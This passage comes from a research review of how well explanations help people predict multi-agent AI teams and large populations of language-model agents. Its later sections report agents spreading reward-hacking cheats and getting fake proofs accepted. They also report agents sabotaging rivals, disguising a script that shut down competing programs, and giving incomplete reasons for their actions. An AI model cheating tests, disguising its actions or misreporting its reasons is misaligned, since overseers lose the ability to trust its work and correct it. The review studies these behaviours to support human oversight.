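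The difference is still far too large to be due to chance in who took part. In the least favorable case, where the people who did best with charts were exactly those who did worst with animations, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and its standard error would be 1.0/√116, or about 0.09. The observed difference of 0.9 is almost ten times that. The later papers report the degrees of freedom expected for 88, 20 and 21 people.

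The small number of questions is harder to overcome. All 116 people answered the same four questions about charts and animations. If one of the animations was confusing, adding another thousand people would only give a more precise estimate of that animation's effect.

The participants were also similar in age. In 2022, 107 of the 116 were under 35, and the average age in the later studies was between 22 and 24. The sample screens from 2022 show three robots on small grids. Nobody has shown that a warehouse manager could use a chart with 19 rows.

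All five comparisons come from one line of research, which Boggess brought together in a doctoral dissertation. A replication by another group, using its own questions and baseline, would add more than another study of the same design.

### With and without an explanation

A control group that gets no explanations is important because explanations don't always help. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who played a game with an agent scored no higher with explanations than without.

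Among studies of teams, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* comes closest to the comparison Boggess and colleagues left out. Its 29 participants watched animations of a medic and an engineer searching a grid of 20 rooms for victims. They predicted one agent's next move, then read an explanation of its latest move and predicted again.

The explanations came from four sources:

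- a language model that had the agent's path through a decision tree
- a language model that had examples of the agent's past behavior instead
- a template that put the path through the tree into plain sentences
- a human expert

People predicted better with the language model's tree-based explanations than without any explanation. The size of the improvement is unclear because the main text and the appendix assign the same figures to different comparisons. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4 according to the main text and by 14 according to the appendix. For someone who was right half the time without an explanation, accuracy would rise to 80 or 93 percent, respectively. There was no significant difference between these explanations and the expert's.

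The same figures suggest that a bad explanation can be worse than none. In both versions, the tree-based explanations had a larger advantage over the example-based ones than over no explanation. This implies that the example-based explanations were worse than no explanation, clearly in one version and slightly in the other. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate calculations.

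Despite the difference in quality, people showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations when they compared the two kinds directly. In interviews, some said that an example-based explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing, but they liked it at least as much as the tree-based one because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably spot false statements.

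This is the best evidence that an explanation can help someone predict a member of a team, but it has gaps. People saw an explanation only on their second attempt at predicting the same situation, and no group made a second attempt without one, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. The tutorial also told people to predict "based on the explanation provided," so even someone who doubted the explanation had a reason to follow it.

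The study's selection of cases also favored the explanations. The program explains an action only if the decision tree correctly predicts it. For the agents' two main strategies, the trees mispredicted 4 to 17 percent of actions. The study left out these cases, where an explanation from the tree would be most likely to mislead people.

An explanation of the current move may also contain little information about the next one. When GPT-4 used tree-based explanations to predict the moves of agents that put rescue first, its accuracy was 80 percent while an agent was still on its way to a distant goal, but only 40 percent when the agent was about to reach its goal, because the path through the tree didn't cover what came afterwards. With no information about past behavior, GPT-4 got 65 percent of those latter cases right.

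Finally, the participants predicted one agent at a time. The paper's other rescue experiments used hand-written policies, and this one probably did too. The results therefore don't show whether people could have predicted the joint behavior of a trained team.

### Ratings that don't follow the scores

In the 2022 study, people answered twice as many questions correctly with charts as with animations. But when they rated the explanations on seven statements about quality, they rated the charts significantly higher only for completeness. On average, they rated the animations slightly higher for understanding, reliability and trust, although these differences weren't significant. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked seeing the robots move.

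Ratings of the 2026 summaries showed the same pattern, with a significant difference only for completeness. This time, before asking for ratings, the researchers told people how many questions they had answered correctly, which should have made it easier to notice which summary worked better. When researchers compare seven ratings, there is roughly a 30 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck, but completeness passed both times.

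The 2023 ratings are more worrying because people didn't rate the older explanations significantly less complete than the newer ones, even though the older ones omitted facts they needed and left them with an average of 0.6 correct answers out of 4. Boggess and colleagues point out that participants had no way of knowing how many failures a plan contained. A supervisor with a new team wouldn't know this either, and would feel well informed while missing a fact they needed.

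The same study reports significantly higher ratings for the new explanations on four of the seven statements. For two of these, the test statistic is −1.6, which normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, so the evidence is weak. Ratings did agree with scores for the filtered answers and for the answers with "must" and "may," which people rated higher on all seven statements.

Several other studies of teams asked only for opinions. In 2024, Khaing and colleagues showed people StarCraft videos with and without explanations and asked whether the explanations were clear, useful and satisfying. They report 86.67 percent agreement for a simple battle and 83.33 percent for the harder scenario with eight points on the map, but not how many people took part. The percentages equal 26 and 25 out of 30, but they may be shares of questions rather than of people, because each participant answered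 30 questions (six about each of five games).

In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, 32 people chose the more helpful of two explanations for ten moves by a medic and an engineer. They preferred the language model's explanations to template sentences, and didn't prefer an expert's explanations to the model's. Another five people could ask the model follow-up questions. They mostly found this unnecessary when the agents behaved as expected, but helpful when the agents explored every room before rescuing anyone. The researchers call these results exploratory, but the responses to follow-up questions plausibly suggest that people need explanations most when a team surprises them.

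In the *MIXRTs* study, people judged whether the credit that a method assigned to each StarCraft agent looked reasonable. They rated the MIXRTs soft decision trees higher than VDN or QMIX and judged them fastest, though credit that looks reasonable can still be wrong.

Newer programs can produce many explanations, so testing them with readers is more urgent. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to write accounts of important moments in three team tasks, and reports 100 percent coverage in each. Coverage measures whether the accounts exist, so finding out whether they help would require people to read them and then predict what the teams will do.

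### A study that would settle the question

A better study would use two teams that learned the same task under the same rules but developed different habits. For example, one might usually go to the victim first, while the other might usually clear the obstacle first. Knowing the rules wouldn't help anyone tell these teams apart, so people would need to know the team to predict its behavior correctly.

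The researchers would explain the rules to everyone, assign each person to one of the two teams and divide people at random into four groups:

| Group | What people study | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Nothing more | How far the rules and common sense go |
| Recordings | Unexplained missions by their team | What people learn by watching |
| Explanation | The explanation of their team | What the explanation adds |
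| Swapped explanation | The explanation of the other team, labeled as their own | Whether people follow a false explanation |

All groups except the first would study for the same length of time. The researchers would then take the material away, show everyone new situations, and ask them to predict what the whole team does next, such as which robots go to the victim together. In a second round, people would have their material back while they answered, because supervisors may have it on a screen while they work.

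Researchers would find the correct answers by running the trained team, perhaps 100 times from each situation. Because a team doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation, people should give their predictions as probabilities. Suppose the team goes to the victim first in 80 of 100 runs. If the researchers score each prediction by its squared error, a person who answers "80 percent" has an average error of 0.16. A person who answers "100 percent" gets 0.20, and one who answers "50 percent" gets 0.25. People therefore do better under this scoring if they know how often the team departs from its usual plan.

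Studies should include some situations where the team acts differently from what the explanation implies, and score predictions for these separately, because the explanation could do the most harm there. They should also include situations with a change that neither the explanation nor the recordings cover, such as a missing robot or a blocked path.

Parts of this design already exist. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which isn't about teams, people practiced on 20 cases and then predicted an AI system's decisions in 20 more, without seeing what the system had decided. These predictions were the study's main measure, specified in advance. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) propose having people predict agents' behavior in five unfamiliar scenarios, with an analysis that allows for differences between participants. They haven't run this test, and five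 scenarios would be few. The analysis should also allow for differences between scenarios, so that one unusual map can't determine the result.

If people given the explanation predicted better than those who knew only the rules, but no better than those who had watched recordings, a supervisor could skip the explanation and watch the team instead. If these people predicted better than both groups, they would have learned something from the explanation that they couldn't easily have seen by watching.

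Researchers usually need about 64 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. A study with four groups would require about 256 people, a little more than twice as many as took part in 2022.

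## Evidence from single agents and from people working with agents

Some studies of single agents compare people who get an explanation with people who get none, which most of the team studies do not do. Others measure what happens when a person has to work with an agent.

Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study. Most of the agents studied date from around 2018 to 2021 and play simplified games. Findings about how much people can take in should still hold for newer agents, but those about how the agents behave as partners may not.

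### Predicting one agent, with and without help

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people without AI training an agent playing a small strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. People predicted its choice and then saw what it did. Depending on their group, they also saw

- bars that split the agent's value estimates by kind of reward,
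- saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game that most affected those estimates,
- both, or
- neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both the bars and the maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Those who had seen only one of the two did not do significantly better. However, only eight people noticed a fault in the agent's estimates, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent expected penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking enemies, a leftover from random attacks during training.

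Some of the better descriptions may reflect wording people picked up from the bars more than an understanding of the agent. People got a quarter of the basic marks for writing that the agent tries to maximize its score, and the bars show every choice as a sum of expected points. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximizing the score, 36 had seen the bars.

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three of them, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At four others, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations still predicted correctly. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing. Seeing reasons for past decisions helped people describe the agent, but there is little evidence that it helped them predict the next decision.

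Teams would probably make the overload worse. Four options and six kinds of reward already require 24 bars, and the three rescue robots, with 125 joint actions, would need 750. If a program showed only the two joint actions that an observer asks about, the improvement in descriptions might carry over to teams, because a team's shared reward can be split by kind just as a single agent's can.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, found a clearer gain in prediction. Their explanations follow a hand-drawn diagram that links actions to their effects. In StarCraft II, for instance, the agent trains marines to have more units, which lets it destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. Four groups of 30 people watched five clips of an agent, and three of the groups were also given explanations. All four groups then predicted the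 agent's next action in eight new clips.

| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 | 68% |
| More detailed causal chain | 10.20 | 63% |
| What the action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so a person who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. Madumal and colleagues also scored the answers with no points for "I don't know," and the percentages come from that second scoring. The averages from the two scorings are so close that people can only have chosen "I don't know" about six times in 960. People without explanations were wrong nearly half the time but hardly ever said they were unsure.

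Scores were 2.4 points higher with the simpler causal chains than with no explanation (p = 0.006). Stating only what an action is likely to increase made no significant difference, so relevant text alone was not enough.

Causal chains seem well suited to teams, whose members often make each other's work possible. A chain could run from the ground robots clearing the obstacle to the aerial robot reaching the fire. But part of what people learned from it would again be about the task rather than the particular team. Someone also has to draw the causal diagram correctly. If two robots follow the same light but the diagram has an arrow from one robot to the other, people will learn to expect an influence that doesn't exist.

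Two other studies compared kinds of explanation. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained extra models to estimate how strongly each source of reward affects an agent. The explanations mention, for example, that one route passes dangerous stairs. People predicted the agent's behavior better with these than with standard explanations. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, found that visual answers to questions about an agent led to more trust and understanding than text did. Their text came from the method of Hayes and Shah that Boggess and colleagues later adapted for teams, so a visual version of the team answers would be worth testing.

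### Recognizing priorities and goals

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge which of two kinds of reward an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. They tested 127 people on a driving game and 159 on Pacman. Some participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the program that picks clips where the most is at stake, and others saw randomly chosen moments. Half the groups also saw reward bars, and these groups saw still images instead of videos.

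The bars helped in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Pacman (p = 0.002), and HIGHLIGHTS did not significantly improve overall results for people who already had the bars. Septon and colleagues note that earlier studies by Amir and Amir and by Huber and colleagues found larger benefits from HIGHLIGHTS, and suggest that the driving agents may not have behaved differently enough for the choice of clips to matter.

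Combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged it correctly 55 percent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS clips and bars, 44 percent with random clips and bars, 26 percent with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone, and 18 percent with random clips alone. The difference between 55 and 44 percent is small enough to be due to chance.

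Random clips are close to what people see when they watch an agent, so the study suggests that people can learn something from reward bars that they would not learn from a few minutes of watching. But the bars almost display the answer to the question, and Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. The result should carry over to a supervisor who wants to know whether a rescue team puts speed before safety. I would not extend it to predicting which robot goes where, because two teams with the same priorities can divide the work in opposite ways.

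Towers and colleagues trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Then 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
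| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The saliency maps misled people, since the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Across the study, people were confident or very confident in 54 percent of their answers, but only 35 percent of the answers were right.

Video should suit teams, because a single clip can show all the robots and how their movements fit together. But similar situations become harder to find as agents are added, since more things have to match. A clip from early in training may also show one robot adapting to a partner whose behavior has since changed.

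Driving is closer to teamwork than Pacman is, because a car has to respond to other vehicles. In the study by Gyevnar and colleagues described earlier, people preferred explanations that seemed to refer to a car's purpose. Towers and colleagues' results suggest that people often can't work out an agent's purpose themselves, which is a reason to state it when it is known, though the purpose of a learned team's behavior often isn't known.

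### Working with an agent

In the studies described so far, people only watched. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a task in which they had to choose their own next action to support an agent. Its explanations extend causal chains by naming a later action that the current one makes possible, such as training marines now in order to attack later. The study had 90 participants and three StarCraft-based scenarios. In the collaborative scenario, where a person and an agent had to build a series of structures, people chose the best supporting action 81 percent of the time with the extended explanations, 50 percent with ordinary causal chains and 46 percent with no explanation.

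This is a large gain, and we have good reason to expect something similar in teams, because helping a partner requires knowing what the partner will need next. But participants chose their actions after watching short videos, and each answered only four such questions. In a task with a fixed building order, an explanation that names a later step may also reveal much of the answer. A rescue team, by contrast, can have several useful next steps, and the best one depends on what the other robots are doing.

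*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured how explainable AI affects people's work with a robot in the building game Minecraft. The robot collects and crafts materials for a human builder. It followed hand-written decision trees, so the results don't depend on a learning method that may now be outdated.

In a first experiment, 48 people watched recordings with no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot was doing, or the robot's decision tree. Every two minutes, they answered questions while the game was hidden. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's current decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their answers about what the robot would do next.

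In the second experiment, 30 people built a house of 89 pieces with the robot, once with each kind of explanation. The researchers divided them by how fast they had built the same house alone. The 13 slower builders ("novices") finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation or with the tree. The 17 faster builders ("experts") took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the screen showed both the robot's policy and its guess about what they were doing.

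The tree improved people's predictions when they had nothing else to do, but didn't help them build. Paleja and colleagues think that reading explanations took more of the experts' attention than it saved. Experts may also have already known what to expect from the robot, since it was designed to be cooperative. The novice and expert groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing the data, so the difference between them needs to be replicated. People rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they had the tree than when they had no explanation, although the robot was the same and the tree made neither group faster.

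Reading a tree would very probably also take up the attention of someone supervising a team. Each tree in this experiment had only four possible outcomes, whereas each of the seven traffic-light trees for Ingolstadt could have 16. But a supervisor who isn't building anything has more time to read, and a team of robots is harder to predict from common sense than one helpful robot. A reasonable design would show a short phrase during the mission and keep the tree for planning beforehand or for reviewing what went wrong.

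The 2026 study mentioned earlier, of a game played with an agent, found no gain in scores from explanations either.

### Good scores and unpopular partners

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on each other's hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a learned agent and with one that followed hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. There was no statistical difference in the scores, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. Players found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well, according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*

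This experiment shows that the human member of a team can notice a problem that the team's score doesn't reflect. Similarly, a supervisor could be satisfied with a rescue team's results but unable to tell when to step in. The experiment compared partners, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped.

The dislike may be specific to that generation of agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested a wider range of Hanabi agents with 241 people, including one trained to rely on the state of the game instead of guesses about other players' habits. Other measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents, predicted people's preferences better than the final score did. If that holds in other tasks, researchers could use the cross-play tests they already run on teams to identify early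 which partners people will dislike.

Studies still use older agents. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. Its purpose was to develop questionnaires about cooperation, and a negative rating of the learned agent would be weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

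### Measures that team studies could borrow

Gyevnar and Towers propose several objective measures besides having people predict an agent's next action or overall goal. People could predict the agent's next subgoal, although researchers don't agree on how to define a subgoal and may have to label them by hand. People could also say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For the rescue robots, they might choose which change would send the second ground robot to the obstacle first: moving the victim, removing the fire or delaying the aerial robot. Researchers can check the answer by making the change in a simulation. This measure suits teams particularly well because the change can be to a teammate.

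For joint work, they suggest measuring the result, the time taken and the number of conflicts, such as two agents attempting the same job or blocking each other. They acknowledge that a team can finish a task without any explanation. Conflicts are harder to count, but they are closer to what an explanation of a team should improve. For example, a person who knows that the second ground robot is going to the victim can send the first one elsewhere. The count needs to be read alongside the result, since a person who does nothing will cause no conflicts.

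*XRL-Bench* (2024) warns against relying too heavily on human evaluation, because people favor simple explanations and researchers may end up optimizing for persuasiveness. It therefore scores explanations by automatic tests of fidelity and stability. The warning is fair for ratings but applies much less to predictions scored against what the agents do, where a persuasive but false explanation would lower people's scores. Automatic tests are still useful for rejecting unfaithful explanations before recruiting participants, but they couldn't have shown that the experts in Paleja and colleagues' study built more slowly with an accurate explanation on the screen.

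## From small teams to large populations of agents

The explanation methods described so far come mostly from work with small teams, and there is an argument that they can't go much further:

- An account of a team's joint behavior gets longer with every added agent.
- The amount that a person can read and remember stays the same.
- Beyond some number of agents, therefore, no account is both faithful and readable.

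The conclusion is too strong. "The robots never enter an aisle from both ends" could be true of two robots or two thousand, and it takes one line either way. At most, the premises show that no *complete* account stays readable as the number of agents grows. Readers do have limits, since even someone who asks for one part of the account at a time has to know which part to ask for, but it is much less certain that accounts grow with every agent.

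### How fast accounts grow

The policy abstraction that Boggess and colleagues built in 2022 can grow exponentially with the number of robots. For N robots with F true-or-false features each, it can have up to 2^(N·F) states, so adding a robot with six features multiplies the maximum by 64. The worst-case work of answering a "when" question is proportional to 3ⁿ / ln n, where n is the total number of features across all robots, so going from three six-feature robots to four multiplies the work by more than 600.

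Trained teams use only a small part of this space:

| Task | Robots | Abstract states | Transitions | Clauses in the filtered "when" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 2 | 8 | 62 | 4 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 387 | 5 |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | 1,500 | 7 |
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 | 4 |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | 5,048 | 6 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | 4,985 | 10 |
| Foraging | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 |
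| Foraging | 4 | 15 | 355 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 | 5,841 | 2 |

Even with a single feature per robot, 19 warehouse robots could have 524,288 abstract states, but they reached only 114. Boggess and colleagues describe the growth in reached states as exponential, but the rate varies widely. Between 4 and 19 warehouse robots, the number of states rose by about 14 percent per robot. In foraging, it roughly doubled with each added robot from the fourth to the ninth. In the rescue task, adding a fourth robot multiplied the number by almost 12, and adding a fifth hardly changed it.

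These counts come from one trained team per row and at most 10,000 steps of testing, so they leave out states that a team seldom reaches. The answers grew even less than the abstractions, partly because the user's relevance rules had already removed most features.

In Boggess and colleagues' 2026 paper, however, a smaller team produced the longer explanation. Four warehouse robots with 19 tasks between them produced a "when" answer with no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, whereas nine rescue robots with seven tasks produced an answer with 11 conditions in all. The researchers attribute the warehouse result to highly asynchronous execution. For example, if the four robots do five, five, five and four tasks, each working alone, their logs fix the order of 36 of the 171 pairs of tasks and leave the other 135 unknown. Joint tasks would fix the order of more pairs.

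The computation needed to build the diagrams for decentralized teams grows in a similar way. In the worst case, it is proportional to N·T² + T⁴ for N agents and T tasks, so doubling the number of agents at most doubles it, while doubling the number of tasks can multiply it by up to 16.

The length of an explanation therefore depends less on the number of agents than on how many different things they do and how much each one's behavior depends on the others. An explanation of a thousand robots that all follow one rule and ignore each other need only state that rule. But some questions get harder with every added agent. A full table of who influences whom has 342 entries for 19 robots and almost 100 million for 10,000.

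### What shorter accounts leave out

Boggess and colleagues suggest that users of large systems restrict a summary to the agents and tasks they care about, such as nearby robots. This can also remove information about the robots kept in the summary. Suppose robot 1's log lists A and then B, robot 2's log lists C and then D, and robot 3 helped with B and later with C. Together, the logs establish the order A, B, C, D. If a supervisor filters out robot 3, nothing connects B to C, and the program can no longer determine whether robot 1's tasks came before robot 2's.

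Grouping agents that behave alike shortens an explanation in a different way. If 19 robots can each be idle, loading, carrying or charging, there are 4¹⁹ combinations, or about 275 billion. An observer who doesn't need to tell the robots apart only needs the number in each state, which reduces the possibilities to 1,540.

Counting how many agents are at each task can preserve information about their coordination. For the two robots that divide tasks X and Y between them, counting gives "one robot at each task in 80 percent of runs, both at X in 20 percent." Separate percentages for each robot leave out how often the two split up. But the counts don't show which robot is at which task, which a manager needs to know before sending robot 1 for repairs.

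Group membership can also change. The website tbreak summarizes a September 2026 study of 100 agents trying to prove mathematical results. After one agent found a way to get fake proofs accepted, the agents split into exploiters, converts, whistleblowers and solvers that remained unaware of the exploit. These four labels make the behavior of 100 agents easier to follow, but every convert must have belonged to a different group earlier. A supervisor who sorted agents by their past behavior would therefore have misjudged the ones that were about to change.

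A mean-field description replaces all of an agent's partners with an average. It assumes that each agent responds to the share of the population taking each action, so a single equation can predict how those shares change, however many agents there are.

Experiments by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, make it possible to try this out. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 language-model agents, which wrote code for problems with a faulty test. Only forbidden cheating could pass the test. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, and another 64 always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. If cheaters were scattered at random, the share of cheaters in the next round would be

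x_next = 0.02 + 0.42 · [1 − (1 − q)⁶],

where q is the current share of cheaters among all 256 agents, and the expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of six neighbors cheats.

On the first problem, 11 percent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. If Vaid's percentages cover only the 191 agents that made their own choices, the equation predicts 20, 28 and 34 percent for the next three rounds. The actual share after three rounds was 30 percent. Some agreement is expected because the 44 and 2 percent come from the same experiment. Cheating reached 34 percent in networks with random links and 26 percent in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbors were also each other's neighbors. Vaid notes that the design had little power to compare the two kinds of network, but a lower figure for clustered networks makes sense because cheaters with overlapping neighbors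 expose fewer new agents.

Even an accurate average doesn't give a supervisor enough information to contain the spread. An average of 30 percent describes neither the agents with a cheating neighbor nor those without one, and it doesn't show where either group is.

### When a crowd is easier to predict than a team

Suppose each agent chooses task X with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ. The share of N agents that choose X then has a standard deviation of

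√( p(1 − p) · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ] ).

If p is 0.6 and the agents choose independently (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of the share choosing the action is 35 percentage points for two agents and half a point for 10,000. An observer could predict the large population's behavior almost exactly without being able to predict what any one agent will do. But if the correlation is only 0.1, the standard deviation for 10,000 agents is still about 15 points, and adding more agents would barely reduce it.

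Populations of language models show both patterns. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. They repeated this with 13 models. When 1,440 agents chose without seeing each other's recommendations, any two random halves of the population gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. In separate populations of 720, agents could see how many recommendations each song had so far. These populations ended up with different favorites from one another, even though they had the same model and songs.

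An observer who knew the songs' independent appeal, and knew that agents favor songs with high counts, could have explained the agents' choices correctly and briefly but could not have predicted which song would win. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did for all 13 models when the list put the most recommended songs first, and for 12 of them when the list was in random order. For such a population, showing observers the first few choices would be more useful than giving them a better description of the typical agent.

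Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index were less prone to herding, so the effect may be weaker in the newest models. But even they didn't reliably return to the songs that agents preferred independently. In an earlier experiment with people, the popular songs moved closer to people's independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 groups.

Agents can also make correlated choices because they share a model, even when they don't see each other's choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop." In another experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity all began sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

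This similarity makes individual agents easier to predict, since watching one shows what many others will do. But when one agent makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, where they will have different backgrounds and run on models from different companies.

### Populations that communicate in text

Some of these populations are already large. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came from about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, according to Live Science. A computer checked the proof, so people could trust it without understanding how the agents divided the work. Few other tasks have such a check, and a correct result doesn't show what else the agents did.

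Language-model agents have no fixed list of tasks that a program could chart, so researchers have to decide what to count. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. It measured the share of proposed code changes that each swarm merged into the shared program, and how much of the files an agent worked on came from other agents. Swarms of older models merged few of their changes. Swarms of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but each agent kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 swarms both merged most changes and worked on shared files. An observer who saw only the merge rate would have mistaken separate work for teamwork. Neither measure reflected the quality of the games, which were all bad.

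A language model can also do the counting. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model, built software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases, and also a cost limit, but it was impossible to meet both. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's software. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

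To find out why, the researchers had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. These labels work much like the true-or-false features of a policy abstraction. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for the three labels in a regression reduced the gap to 4 points, so the labels account for 84 percent of it. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own assignments and leave problems with the whole program unaddressed.

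This is a readable account of nine agents, and it helps explain why teams did better when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, a remedy the researchers had already tested. But the labeling model had access to each run's final result. Although it had to support each label with a quotation, a bad result could still have influenced which passages it selected, which would exaggerate how much the labels explain. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same labels explained the gap less clearly.

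Researchers can ask something close to a contrastive question by editing what an agent reads and leaving everything else unchanged. Vaid showed agents a teammate's cheat and varied only the label on it. When the record listed the cheat as accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. The share fell to 68 percent when the record also listed an audit that had reversed the acceptance. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time.

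In their written reasoning, agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. This was a real reason but not the only one, since most agents also copied a cheat that an audit had rejected. Vaid suggests that agents also copy because the record shows them a method that works. An observer who relied on the agents' stated reasons would expect rejecting cheats to stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

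The answer also depends on the model. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw a cheat accepted.

Changing one agent's input is also the way to test for influence, but real incidents usually lack such a test. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents appear to have picked up bad behavior from a message board. The foundation says the strength of this effect is unclear, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. A log would show agents reading the board and then cheating, whether the board persuaded them or merely attracted those already inclined to cheat.

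Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Conversable Complexity*, arguing that populations of language-model agents are unusually open to inspection because the agents communicate in ordinary language. Observers can read their messages, examine the files and tools they leave behind, and ask them why they acted. They can also use existing methods for single models, such as testing inputs or examining a network's internal activity. The researchers warn that agents' reports about themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend comparing several kinds of evidence.

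Anthropic's experiments show why the warning matters. Three agents had orders to convert the same program into three different languages. They didn't know about each other at first, then concluded that the others were sabotaging them and fought back. One planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's, and another gave a harmless-looking name to a script that shut down competing programs. An observer who trusted the names on the screen would have blamed the wrong agent or seen nothing wrong. The agents' private reasoning revealed the disguises, but nobody can read 10,000 such records, so a program would have to select or summarize them and might leave something out.

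Vaid also looked inside one small open model for a signal associated with permission to cheat. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, the signal averaged 0.49 when agents saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when they saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this only weakly supports the idea that the label works as permission. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the problem that a monitor may classify a population's behavior correctly without a good account of what inside the models produced it, and Vaid's measurement starts to address this.

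Other methods have no obvious counterpart. The agents in these studies don't choose actions from a team value estimate, so there is no estimate to split by kind of reward or by agent. Decision trees such as HYDRAVIPER's need a short list of possible actions, which an agent that can write any message or program doesn't have.

### Treating the group as one agent

If a swarm had a goal of its own, an observer could describe it as a single agent, and the description would be just as short for ten thousand members as for ten. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) discuss this possibility with the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the concept of group agency. On this view, collectives such as corporations and states are best understood as agents with goals, and people already speak of what a company wants or believes.

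A well-known voting problem shows why a group's views may not be readable from its members' views. Suppose three agents should attempt a rescue only if the victim is alive and the route is clear:

| | Victim alive? | Route clear? | Attempt the rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Agent 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

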